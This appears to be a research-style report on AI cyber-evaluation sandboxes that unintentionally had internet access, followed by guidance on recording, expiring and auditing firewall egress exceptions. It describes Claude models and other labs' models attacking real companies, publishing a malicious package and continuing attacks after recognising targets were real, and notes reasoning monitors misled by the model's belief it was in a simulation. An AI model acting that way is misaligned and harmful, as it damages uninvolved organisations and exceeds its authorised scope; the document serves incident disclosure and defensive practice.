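OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face intrusion led Anthropic to search its own records for similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports a review of 141,006 runs. In six of them, Claude models entered the systems of three real organisations. In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, a single run from January 2026 that the first search had missed. Irregular built the evaluations used in all seven runs.

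Anthropic's prompt told the models that they were in a simulation and had no internet access, but machines in Irregular's environment had live access. Anthropic says neither company knew this and blames a misunderstanding between them, but does not explain what each had assumed. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says only that internet access was "unintentionally made available". Irregular had built the network and Anthropic had described it to the model, but neither had checked that the two matched.

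The consequences were more serious than in AISI's case. Irregular had invented a company for one exercise without noticing that a real domain had the same name. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company and gained access to several hundred rows of its data. In another exercise, Mythos 5 published a malicious package on Python's public registry. The package stayed up for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. An internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. By 30 July, Anthropic had reached two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

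No company has published when the connection first opened. The earliest known intrusion was in January, and Anthropic stopped its cyber evaluations on 23 July, so at least some of the environments were open at times over about six months. Irregular says it fixed the problem before Anthropic's disclosure.

Other laboratories had used the same contractor, Irregular. On 29 July, Irregular told OpenAI that OpenAI's models had also reached the internet and attacked a real website whose name matched a fictional target. OpenAI says its models had also been told they had no internet access. Semafor reports that Meta's models also compromised outside organisations in Irregular's tests. The Record reports that Meta likewise blamed a misconfigured environment, and that Irregular has not said how many incidents there were in total.

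Irregular traces the fault to a single evaluation scenario, but Anthropic says its three July incidents each involved a different scenario. Irregular may be counting only the exercise with the clashing name. The remedy depends on how far the fault extended. An operator can withdraw one faulty scenario, but a faulty network setting may affect every scenario that uses it. Anthropic's incidents look more like the result of a faulty setting.

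| | AISI | Anthropic's tests at Irregular |
|---|---|---|
| Intended network | Open | Closed |
| Actual network | Open | Open |
| What the prompt said about the internet | Nothing on how to use it | That there was no access |
| First known unsanctioned action | 25 July 2026 | January 2026 |
| How the evaluator found out | A security alert on 28 July | A search of old transcripts in July and August |

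### Why nobody noticed for months

Irregular says such tests are hard to monitor. A new model typically goes through thousands of simulations in 48 to 72 hours. The agents' task is to attack, so ordinary security tools flag the permitted attacks along with the forbidden ones. Irregular says the incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps.

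This difficulty applies to judging what an agent is doing, but network monitoring can use a simpler test. If an environment is supposed to be closed, any connection to an outside address is a fault, whatever the agent intended. An alert on the first such connection would not have had to separate good attacks from bad ones.

Finding the same fault afterwards took far more work than a single connection attempt before each run, which would have taken seconds. After Anthropic learned that its first search had missed a case, it scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This turned up no further incidents of similar severity.

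METR (2026) reported in August that an initial scan of its evaluations found no evidence of agents hacking third parties. Hawk's offline default may have helped prevent this, although an initial scan can miss cases, as Anthropic's did.

The models were not a dependable safeguard either. In July, Anthropic thought Claude had attacked real systems because Claude believed they were part of the exercise. By September, Anthropic had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards that belief despite considerable evidence against it. Anthropic reran Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript, edited to make it clearer that the environment was real. The model's behaviour hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous. The internal research model had originally stopped its attack when it realised the target was real, but it carried on in most reruns.

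Software that monitors a model's reasoning can be misled in the same way. New monitors of this type missed the Mythos 5 incident when Anthropic tested them on the old transcripts, because they accepted the model's reasoning that nothing was real. Anthropic's separate monitors for blocking actions during a run reliably caught these behaviours. A closed network would have stopped the package from reaching the public registry regardless of what the model or its monitor concluded.

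### Realism and the people outside

Irregular still argues that a realistic test sometimes needs controlled internet access. Real attackers use the internet to find tools and research their targets. Without that access, a dangerous model may get a low score, and its developer may then release it with too few safeguards. That release could also harm outsiders, so a closed test is not automatically safer for the public.

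A closed test can also distort a model's behaviour. Anthropic met this problem when it recreated the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, took harmful actions less often than Mythos 5, and only after stating that the environment was simulated. Because they were right, Anthropic is cautious about using the result to predict how they would behave towards real systems. An evaluator may therefore overestimate the danger after seeing an attack in a closed range, or underestimate it because a tool was missing.

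AISI's runs are some evidence for open testing, because they revealed attempts to manipulate real people that AISI had never seen before. However, Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that AISI's follow-up in October found other models also carrying out unauthorised attacks on software projects in simulated tests. This weakens the case for needing real victims, because evaluators can evidently observe this kind of behaviour without a real project, even if its frequency in the simulation is hard to interpret.

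The objection to open access is that outsiders bear a risk they never accepted. The Spanish-language publication Diario TI argues that realism does not entitle evaluators to experiment on other people's infrastructure or contact people who don't know about the test. The maintainer whom Mythos 5 tried to deceive had no chance to refuse or prepare. AISI acknowledges that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

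The objection seems a stronger basis for the default setting than the case for realism. Agents need tools, information and convincing targets for a realistic test, but an evaluator can supply much of that without connecting them to outsiders. Realism justifies an open connection only where no substitute would answer the evaluation's question, and the evaluator should then have to show that it can stop a run before it harms outsiders.

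### Options between closed and open

Diario TI proposes that evaluations advance in stages, from simulated networks and copied services to authorised targets, with outside systems reserved for exceptional cases. Each stage removes a different obstacle to realism:

| Option | What it adds to the test | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated network | Machines that the agent may attack freely | The agent may recognise the simulation |
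| Copies of real services | A code host or package registry that the agent can search and write to | Building copies that behave convincingly |
| Listed targets with consent | Real systems and their real defences | Shared platforms serve people who have not agreed |
| Human approval of each outside action | Services that nobody can copy | Reviewers have to keep up with the agents |

A copied code host would probably have met most of AISI's needs for the exercise. The agents could have found tools there, submitted code and written to simulated maintainers, and AISI could have observed an attempted deception without involving real people. The copy must have no live connection, or agents could reach outside the sandbox through it, as they could through a connected package server.

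Consent works best when one organisation owns the whole target. A company can agree to an attack on its own test servers, and the network policy can then permit only those addresses. The agreement also has to cover any supplier whose systems the agent might enter through the target. GitHub could not consent to an attack on behalf of every maintainer who uses its site.

Human approval is hard to apply to whole runs. The seven runs in Anthropic's incidents each involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, and no reviewer could examine every request across thousands of runs. Diario TI would require approval only for actions that change something outside the sandbox, such as creating an account or publishing a package. Under that rule, the most harmful steps in July would have needed a person's approval. Approval becomes practical when copies and mirrors handle nearly all requests, leaving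 few for a person to review.

Diario TI also recommends that the team measuring a model's maximum ability not decide alone whether a connection stays open. That team has a reason to let a promising run continue, and no one represents the people at risk when the decision is made.

### What the laboratory and the contractor owe each other

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out practices for every organisation that tests the company's pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards. By default, a cyber evaluation should have no internet access. Its only outside connection should be to the model's API, with the keys kept outside the sandbox. The evaluator should verify this setup before every evaluation. If a test needs the internet, Anthropic and the evaluator first determine whether they can reliably detect and halt a run that leaves its scope. Anthropic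 paused external cyber evaluations of pre-release models after the incidents and resumed them under these terms.

The practices also call for instructing the model "You should not access the internet" instead of telling it that it has no access. The instruction still applies if somebody misconfigures the network, but a claim of no access would then be false and would give the model a reason to treat real systems as simulated.

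Irregular plans a clearer process for agreeing each exercise's set-up and assumptions with its customers. Semafor reports that Irregular has also cut off internet access for the models it tests. OpenAI said in August that it would review how it agrees scope with outside testers and how it assesses their requests for internet access.

These measures address the misunderstanding only if both organisations work from the same document. The contractor controls the network and the laboratory usually writes at least part of the prompt, so each can do its own job correctly and still produce a false description. A short written statement of the intended network state would give them something to check against. For a closed exercise it might read:

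- Agents and target machines have no route to the internet, over IPv4 or IPv6, and cannot look up public names.
- The only outside connection is to the model's API, through a gateway that holds the key.
- The contractor tests these conditions before each run and sends the laboratory the result.
- If any test connection succeeds, the run does not start.

The test for internet access has to cover every machine in the exercise. Anthropic says the machines Claude accessed as part of the evaluation had live internet access. A test run only on the agent's starting machine could find no connection while a target inside the range had one, and an agent that broke into that target, as its task required, would then gain internet access. The laboratory can also run the test itself, by sending a trusted script through the same tools the agent will use, instead of relying on the contractor's word.

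Irregular plans to continuously recheck fictional names against real domains, because someone may register a matching domain after the exercise is written. This is a useful second precaution, but traffic from a network that has passed the connection test can't reach the real domain anyway.

A connection test would not have changed AISI's runs, because AISI intended the network to be open. When open access is intended, the statement also has to give the reason for the access and the actions it covers. With an entry such as "internet access, to download tools", a reviewer could have asked why the agents could also create accounts and send messages.

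## How exceptions are recorded, given an end date and audited

The person who approves an exception knows why the task needs the connection. Six months later, the task may be over and the approver may have changed teams, but the connection will still be open unless someone reviews it. Companies have had this problem with firewalls for decades, and Avishai Wool of Tel Aviv University measured how bad the resulting rules were.

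### Errors in corporate firewalls

Wool's *A Quantitative Study of Firewall Configuration Errors* (2004) covers 37 sets of rules from 2000 and 2001. All of them ran on one product, Check Point's FireWall-1, in organisations that included financial companies, energy companies and research labs. The average set had 144 rules and the largest had 2,671. Wool suspected that complicated rule sets contained more mistakes, so he needed a number for complexity:

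RC = rules + objects + i(i − 1)/2

An object is a named group of addresses that a rule can refer to, and i is the number of networks connected to the firewall. The last term is the number of pairs of networks that traffic can pass between, so a firewall connected to four networks has six pairs.

He then looked for 12 kinds of error. He didn't know what each company had meant to allow, so he counted only breaches of common industry guidance, such as letting any service in from outside. Nine of the 12 errors appeared in more than half of the firewalls. A rule set of complexity RC had about ln(RC) + 1.5 errors, which is roughly six at a complexity of 100 and eight at 1,000. Every set with three errors or fewer had a complexity below 100, but two other sets below 100 had six or more.

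Wool (2010), in *Trends in Firewall Configuration Errors*, repeated the exercise on 84 rule sets from 2003 to 2005, of which 54 came from Check Point firewalls and 30 from Cisco's. This time he looked for 36 kinds of error and used a measure that works for both makers. For Check Point it is the number of rules times the number of interfaces, plus the number of objects. For Cisco it is the number of lines in the configuration file minus 50, because even the smallest file has some standard lines that filter nothing. With this measure, FC, the relation was:

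errors ≈ 8 log₁₀(FC) − 10

This predicts 14 errors at a complexity of 1,000 and 22 at 10,000, so a tenfold rise in complexity added 8 of 36 possible errors. In the first study, it added about 2.3 of 12. Both are around a fifth, but the studies measured complexity differently enough that the match may be partly luck.

Nine of the 36 errors concerned outbound traffic, including some of the most common. More than 80% of the firewalls let over 256 internal addresses send email straight to the internet, and more than 60% allowed outbound peer-to-peer file sharing. More than 60% also had a rule that let at least one machine contact any destination using any service. Under a default-deny policy, such a rule is an exception that cancels most of the policy.

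There are good reasons to be careful with these figures. The companies had volunteered for an audit, some probably because they already knew their rules were a mess, and Wool had co-founded the company that sold the auditing software. *Firewall Configuration Errors Revisited* (Wool, 2009) also counts each kind of error once per firewall, however many rules cause it. A long list therefore has more chances to contain each kind, even if its administrators are just as careful with each rule. So the correlation doesn't prove that complexity makes people careless, though Wool thinks it does overwhelm them. In a mailing-list post, Wool (2006) blamed human limits and advised administrators to "keep your config small if you want it to be secure", which is sound advice whether long lists overwhelm people or just give them more chances to make mistakes.

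Check Point had introduced safer default settings in version 4.1, which should have prevented up to five of the first study's 12 errors. The average number of errors fell only from 9.63 to 7.17. Wool suggests that companies probably kept their old rules unchanged when they upgraded. In the second study, newer software made no noticeable difference. If a vendor shortens a preset allowlist, the change may likewise do little for customers who copied the old list into their own configuration.

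Neither study counted rules that nobody used or owned, so their results don't show how many of the errors were forgotten exceptions. The nearest thing to evidence is that firewalls on Sun computers tended to have more errors. Wool thought this might be because they had longer histories and a succession of administrators, but he had no data on the age of individual rules.

GitLab (2026) argues that any workload that runs code behind an egress list has the same structure, which would include sandboxes. I think the difficulty of checking a long list also applies to any list that people add to by hand.

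Wool's formulas don't usefully measure a sandbox allowlist of 200 domains, because most of the errors he counts (21 of 36) concern inbound traffic and a sandbox often has a single list for a single connection.

Exceptions are harder to manage in sandboxes than in offices for two reasons. A program may copy one faulty rule into thousands of sandboxes within minutes. An agent stuck on a task may also try every connection it has, so it could find an overly broad outbound rule. In an office, such a rule can go unnoticed for years because employees have no reason to look for it.

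### What the standards require

The formal process for exceptions comes mostly from SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls. Control SC-7 covers protecting a system's boundary, and two of its numbered enhancements deal with exceptions.

Enhancement 5 is the default-deny rule. *SC-7 (05) Boundary Protection* on myctrl.tools reproduces its wording, which applies the rule to inbound and outbound traffic to allow only connections that are "essential and approved".

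Enhancement 4, as described in Aerospace Corporation's *SC-7(4)*, requires an organisation to document each exception with "a supporting mission or business need and duration of that need", review exceptions at an interval it chooses, and remove those no longer supported by an explicit need. This wording appears to be current. NIST's web page *Public Comments on SP 800-53 Controls*, last updated in July 2026, gives 5.2.0, from August 2025, as the latest release and does not list SC-7 among the controls it changed.

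Enhancement 4 is titled "External Telecommunications Services", so an operator could read it as excluding connections to the organisation's own servers. On that reading, OpenAI's package server would have needed no entry. For a sandbox, it makes more sense to apply the same duties to all outbound rules, including those for internal servers.

A rule can also outlast its documented duration, because the enhancement asks for removal after a review and does not require the rule to stop working on the day the need ends. FedRAMP, the US government's programme for approving cloud services, sets the review interval, which Cloudaware gives as at least every 180 days, or whenever a change in the threat environment warrants a review. If a team needs a connection for two days and gets it the morning after a review, the connection could stay open for almost six months without breaching the interval.

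The second trigger may be more useful for AI work than the first. Putting a more capable model in the same sandbox changes the threat, even if the network stays the same. AISI had accepted open internet access for earlier models and was slow to revisit that decision. An operator could prevent this delay with a written rule that an exception approved for one model does not apply to a more capable one without a new review.

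The Art of Service's *FedRAMP Moderate SC-7(4): External Telecommunications Services* matches the NIST enhancement to requirement 1.2.5 of PCI DSS 4.0, the security standard for companies that handle payment cards. Under that requirement, a company has to justify the services, protocols and ports it allows. This is useful on a network with many kinds of traffic. In a sandbox, nearly every exception is encrypted web traffic on port 443, and a justification of the port would cover a file-sharing site as well as a package registry, so the record also has to name the host.

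NIST's companion publication, SP 800-53A, covers how to assess these controls. When NIST presented the draft of its fifth revision, it wrote that assessments "are not about checklists" and should establish whether controls work as intended and produce the desired outcome. Finding a complete set of forms is therefore only part of an assessment. The probes run before each test in *Permission Denied*, under a policy derived from SC-7, come closer to what NIST describes.

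According to myctrl.tools' *3.13.6[b]—Network Communication by Exception Assessment [b]*, one assessment objective in SP 800-171A, a related standard, is that the organisation allows network traffic "by exception". A policy with 500 exceptions that nobody needs could pass a literal check of that objective.

### A register entry for one exception

An exception register puts the documentation in one place. Suppose a team is evaluating agents on data analysis. The sandbox's starting image has the common Python packages, but a few tasks need others, and the team asks for two weeks of access to the company's pull-through cache. The entry might read:

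| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Number | E-17, repeated in the live rule |
| Task | Data-analysis evaluation, second batch: install Python packages missing from the image |
| Destination | packages.example.internal, port 443 |
| Method | GET, under the Python path only |
| Credential | A separate read-only token for each sandbox, valid until the sandbox closes |
| Transitive reach | pypi.org and files.pythonhosted.org, enforced by a firewall outside the server |
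| Owner | The engineer running the evaluation, with a named deputy |
| Approver | A security engineer from another team |
| Compensating control | If the server contacts any third site, an alert stops the evaluation |
| End date | 14 December, 18:00 UTC, or the end of the batch if that comes first |
| Automatic removal | The proxy refuses requests under E-17 from that time, and a test request must then fail |

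People are most likely to skip the credential and transitive-reach fields, which would have been the most revealing ones at OpenAI. An accurate entry for its package server would have shown a shared credential that could write files and a server with open internet access. An approver could have objected to that without knowing of any flaw in the software.

But the fields help only if somebody checks them. A hurried approver could have written "package downloads" in the transitive-reach field, which describes what the server is for, not what it can contact. The example names the firewall that enforces the limit so that an auditor can inspect it.

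The owner should be a person rather than a team mailbox, because someone has to notice when the task has finished. People leave, so the register should flag an entry as soon as its owner's account closes. The approver needs to be independent enough of the task to refuse the exception. A compensating control makes up for part of the protection the exception removes. It has to work when the exception is misused, so an alert that nobody has the authority to act on wouldn't qualify.

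Two tasks that need the same destination should have separate entries. If they share one, the team that finishes first can't close it without breaking the other team's work, and the easiest option is to keep extending it. With separate entries, access to the destination ends when the last entry does.

The resolver, the logging service and the vendor's telemetry also need entries in the register, each with an owner on the platform team. A preset allowlist needs an entry that includes a dated copy of its domains. If the entry gives only the name "Balanced preset", it will not change when the vendor adds a storage service to the preset.

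### When the end date arrives

Many registers handle an exception's end date by emailing its owner, but the connection stays open if nobody replies. The owner may be on leave or may have left the organization, and even an attentive owner gains nothing by closing a connection that might turn out to be needed. Automatic removal closes the connection unless someone who still needs it says so.

There are two common ways to enforce an exception's end date. A scheduled job can delete the rule on that date, which is simple, but if the job crashes, the rule stays in force. Alternatively, the proxy can check the end date on every request. An expired rule then stops matching even if no scheduled job runs, provided that the proxy's clock is right and nobody on the sandbox side can change it.

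Deleting a rule may also leave parts of the path in place. A connection opened before the deadline can stay open after the rule is gone, a problem General Reasoning had to guard against when switching policies. A token may still be valid for another route to the same server. If a second firewall repeats the allowlist, it needs the same change. Removing E-17 would therefore mean revoking its tokens, withdrawing the rule at both layers, closing open connections, and then checking that a request from inside a sandbox fails.

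Closing an exception on its end date can break someone's run at an awkward hour. If an agent is in the middle of a task, losing the exception can also make the task impossible, like OpenAI's spreadsheet and protein-file tasks in May.

It is safer to stop starting sandboxes early enough that they should all finish by the time the exception expires. If each sandbox in the evaluation may run for six hours and E-17 expires at 18:00 on 14 December, the scheduler should start none under it after noon that day. Any sandbox still running at 18:00 should end when the exception does.

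Teams will respond to strict end dates by asking for distant ones. A maximum term helps, perhaps 30 days for a connection to the internet and 90 for an internal service, although these numbers are judgements and no standard sets them. Platform services such as the resolver are always needed, so their end dates serve as review dates. If a review is late, the system could block new workloads until it is done, rather than cut off name lookup for every sandbox.

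### Renewals and emergencies

Renewing an exception should be a new decision, made with better information than was available for the first. By then, the approver can use the traffic log to see whether the task used the connection, which packages it fetched, and whether those packages could now go into the starting image. The approver should also ask whether the model has changed.

Renewals can hide how long an exception has been open. A 14-day exception renewed ten times lasts 22 weeks, but the register may show an entry that is only a few days old. Recording the original start date next to the current end date shows the full duration. After two or three renewals the work is clearly not temporary, and the owner should have to propose a permanent arrangement, such as an offline mirror, or explain why there can't be one.

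Emergencies need a faster route, or people will bypass the process. For example, if a package turns out to have a serious flaw during a long training run and the corrected version is on a host outside the allowlist, one on-call engineer should be able to open that host for a few hours, for the affected sandboxes only. The entry can be short at first, but the rule should expire automatically and a second person should review it the next working day. An emergency exception shouldn't be renewable as an emergency, since by the second day there is time for the normal process. The sandbox may not need the access at all, because a trusted machine outside it could fetch the package and put it on the mirror.

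Closing an outbound path in an emergency should need no approval, because at worst a mistaken closure usually means losing some hours of work.

### An audit of 40 entries

A hypothetical company's register has 40 entries, one for each approved rule. Each entry has a reason, an approver and an end date, so the register will look complete to anyone who reads nothing else.

The auditor exports the 45 rules that the proxy and firewalls are enforcing and matches them to the register by number. Thirty-six have an entry and nine don't. The nine include the resolver, two logging services and a broad permission that an engineer added during an outage. Four of the register's 40 entries have no live rule. Three are for finished tasks, and somebody removed the rules without closing the entries. The fourth is still in use, but the comparison covers only the places she exported rules from, and this destination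 is open through a credential setting on the hosted platform, outside the allowlist, much as a stored key can open a host in Claude Code on the web.

The next step is to check the end dates and owners of the 36 matched entries. Five have expired and three belong to people who have left. One entry has both faults, so seven entries are faulty in all. This check is quick and a program could run it every night, but it doesn't show whether the remaining owners know what their rules allow, or would recognise the rules if asked.

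She then compares what each of the other 29 rules allows with what its entry describes, and finds two that allow more. One permits POST requests where the entry mentions only GET. The other allows connections to a package server. Its entry lists two registries, but the server's own firewall now lets the server contact any site. The sandbox's rule hasn't changed since it was approved, so she can find the difference only by checking the server's connections.

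That leaves 27 rules with a valid record, meaning an entry that is in date, has a current owner, and describes at least as much access as the rule gives:

valid share = live rules with a valid record ÷ all live rules = 27 ÷ 45 = 60%

In the traffic logs for the past 90 days, 12 of the 45 rules carried no traffic, and six of those 12 have a valid record. An unused rule is still a risk, because an agent could find and use it, and nobody will have a clear idea of what normal traffic on it looks like. Some of the 12 may still be needed, since the log may be incomplete or the period too short to include a task that runs twice a year.

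Heavy use doesn't show that a task needs an exception either. Telemetry produces traffic all day whether or not the task needs it. The traffic may also be misuse, as it was on OpenAI's package server in early July, and a reviewer who renewed exceptions by volume would have renewed that one first. To find out whether an exception is needed, the auditor has to run the task without it and see whether the task still works.

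Finally, she starts a sandbox in each of the company's three sandbox groups and tests the rules from inside. Using the agent's account, she tries the permitted destinations and some forbidden ones: an unlisted test site, the cloud metadata address, an internal server, and the test site again over IPv6. In two groups, the rules work as written. In the third, she can reach the unlisted site because the program that installs the rules failed weeks ago. Amazon's live check of its labelled pods found a similar fault. The 60% is meaningless for that group, since its sandboxes can reach everything and the 45 rules have no effect there. Her tests in the other two groups cover only the destinations and methods she tried that day.

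| Step | Finding | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Live rules against the register | 9 of 45 have no entry | Whether the recorded rules are needed |
| Register against live rules | 4 of 40 have no rule | Paths at control points nobody exported |
| Dates and owners | 7 of 36 entries expired, ownerless or both | Whether an owner understands the rule |
| Scope and transitive reach | 2 of 29 rules allow more than recorded | Unknown flaws in the destination |
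| Traffic log, 90 days | 12 of 45 rules unused | Whether a used rule is necessary or an unused one safe |
| Tests from inside | 1 of 3 groups unprotected | Destinations and methods nobody tried |

The valid share is useful for tracking progress, but it makes a bad target. If the company writes an entry for each of the nine unrecorded rules, the share rises to 36 of 45, or 80%, but every path stays open. Deleting the nine rules is safer, yet it raises the share only to 27 of 36, or 75%. The share also gives a single documentation host the same weight as a wildcard that covers a cloud provider's entire storage service.

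So the auditor's list of faults is more useful than her percentage, and it should be ordered by how much network access each fault allows. The unprotected group comes first, and its work should stop until the rules are in force. Next are the package server with open internet access and the permission left over from the outage. The company can remove the expired rules the same day, after telling their owners. Deleting the rules for the resolver and the logging services would stop the platform, so the company has to assign owners to those rules and narrow them. It can delete any other rule without an owner if nobody claims it within a week, preferably starting with one sandbox group in case a task depends on it.

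### What AI developers have published

OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024), published two years before the July intrusion, describes research clusters with a default-deny policy for outbound traffic and an allowlist of authorised destinations. The company acknowledged that research sometimes requires exceptions, which it said it allowed "with appropriate compensating controls".

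In the same text, OpenAI describes AccessManager, a service that handles employees' requests for access to internal resources. Sensitive resources, such as the storage that holds unreleased models, need approval from more than one person, and the access expires unless somebody renews it. A network exception needs a very similar process. However, OpenAI describes this one for people's access to resources, and does not say in that text whether entries on the outbound allowlist also expired.

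Infrastructure changes went through code review by several people, and an automated system enforced the expected configuration, usually several times a day. This protects well against rules that someone adds by hand, like the one left over from the outage in the invented audit. It doesn't help with an exception that is part of the expected configuration but no longer needed, because the system will keep restoring it.

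In 2024 OpenAI used private network links to cloud services wherever it could, partly to keep the allowlist short. In its technical report of August 2026, however, OpenAI lists such links among the connections that may give a sandbox an indirect way out. A short allowlist is easier to review, but the sandbox can still reach a connection that has been moved off the list, and a register that covers only the list will omit it.

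Other accounts of the company's process give little detail. Futurism, citing a Financial Times report, describes a deny-by-default system in which external connections need approval, but does not explain who approves them or how long approval lasts.

The most thorough review that OpenAI has described came after the intrusion. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running where they could execute code or use tools with a path to the internet. It then reviewed the workloads one at a time to decide which could resume. Many were still waiting in mid-August, and safety and alignment work had priority. In effect, OpenAI cancelled its exceptions and required a new approval for each workload. This avoids the weakness of an ordinary review, in which the existing rule stays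 unless someone argues against it. Few organisations would choose to do this regularly because it is slow and expensive, but giving each exception an end date spreads the same work over the year.

OpenAI's newer design has elements of a continuing process. Live web fetching needs case-by-case approval, and the company monitors approved connections for intrusions, data leaving and unusual volume. But in the three OpenAI documents named here, the company does not say who grants these approvals, how long they last or how many are in force. Anthropic's terms for outside evaluators and AISI's new rule on justifying internet access cover when to grant an exception, but not how it ends.

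Developers understandably say little about their exceptions, because a list of permitted destinations would help an attacker. The companies Wool studied had the same concern and gave him their rule sets under non-disclosure agreements, but he could still publish totals. An AI developer could likewise report how many outbound exceptions are active, what share have a valid record, and how old the oldest is, without naming any hosts.
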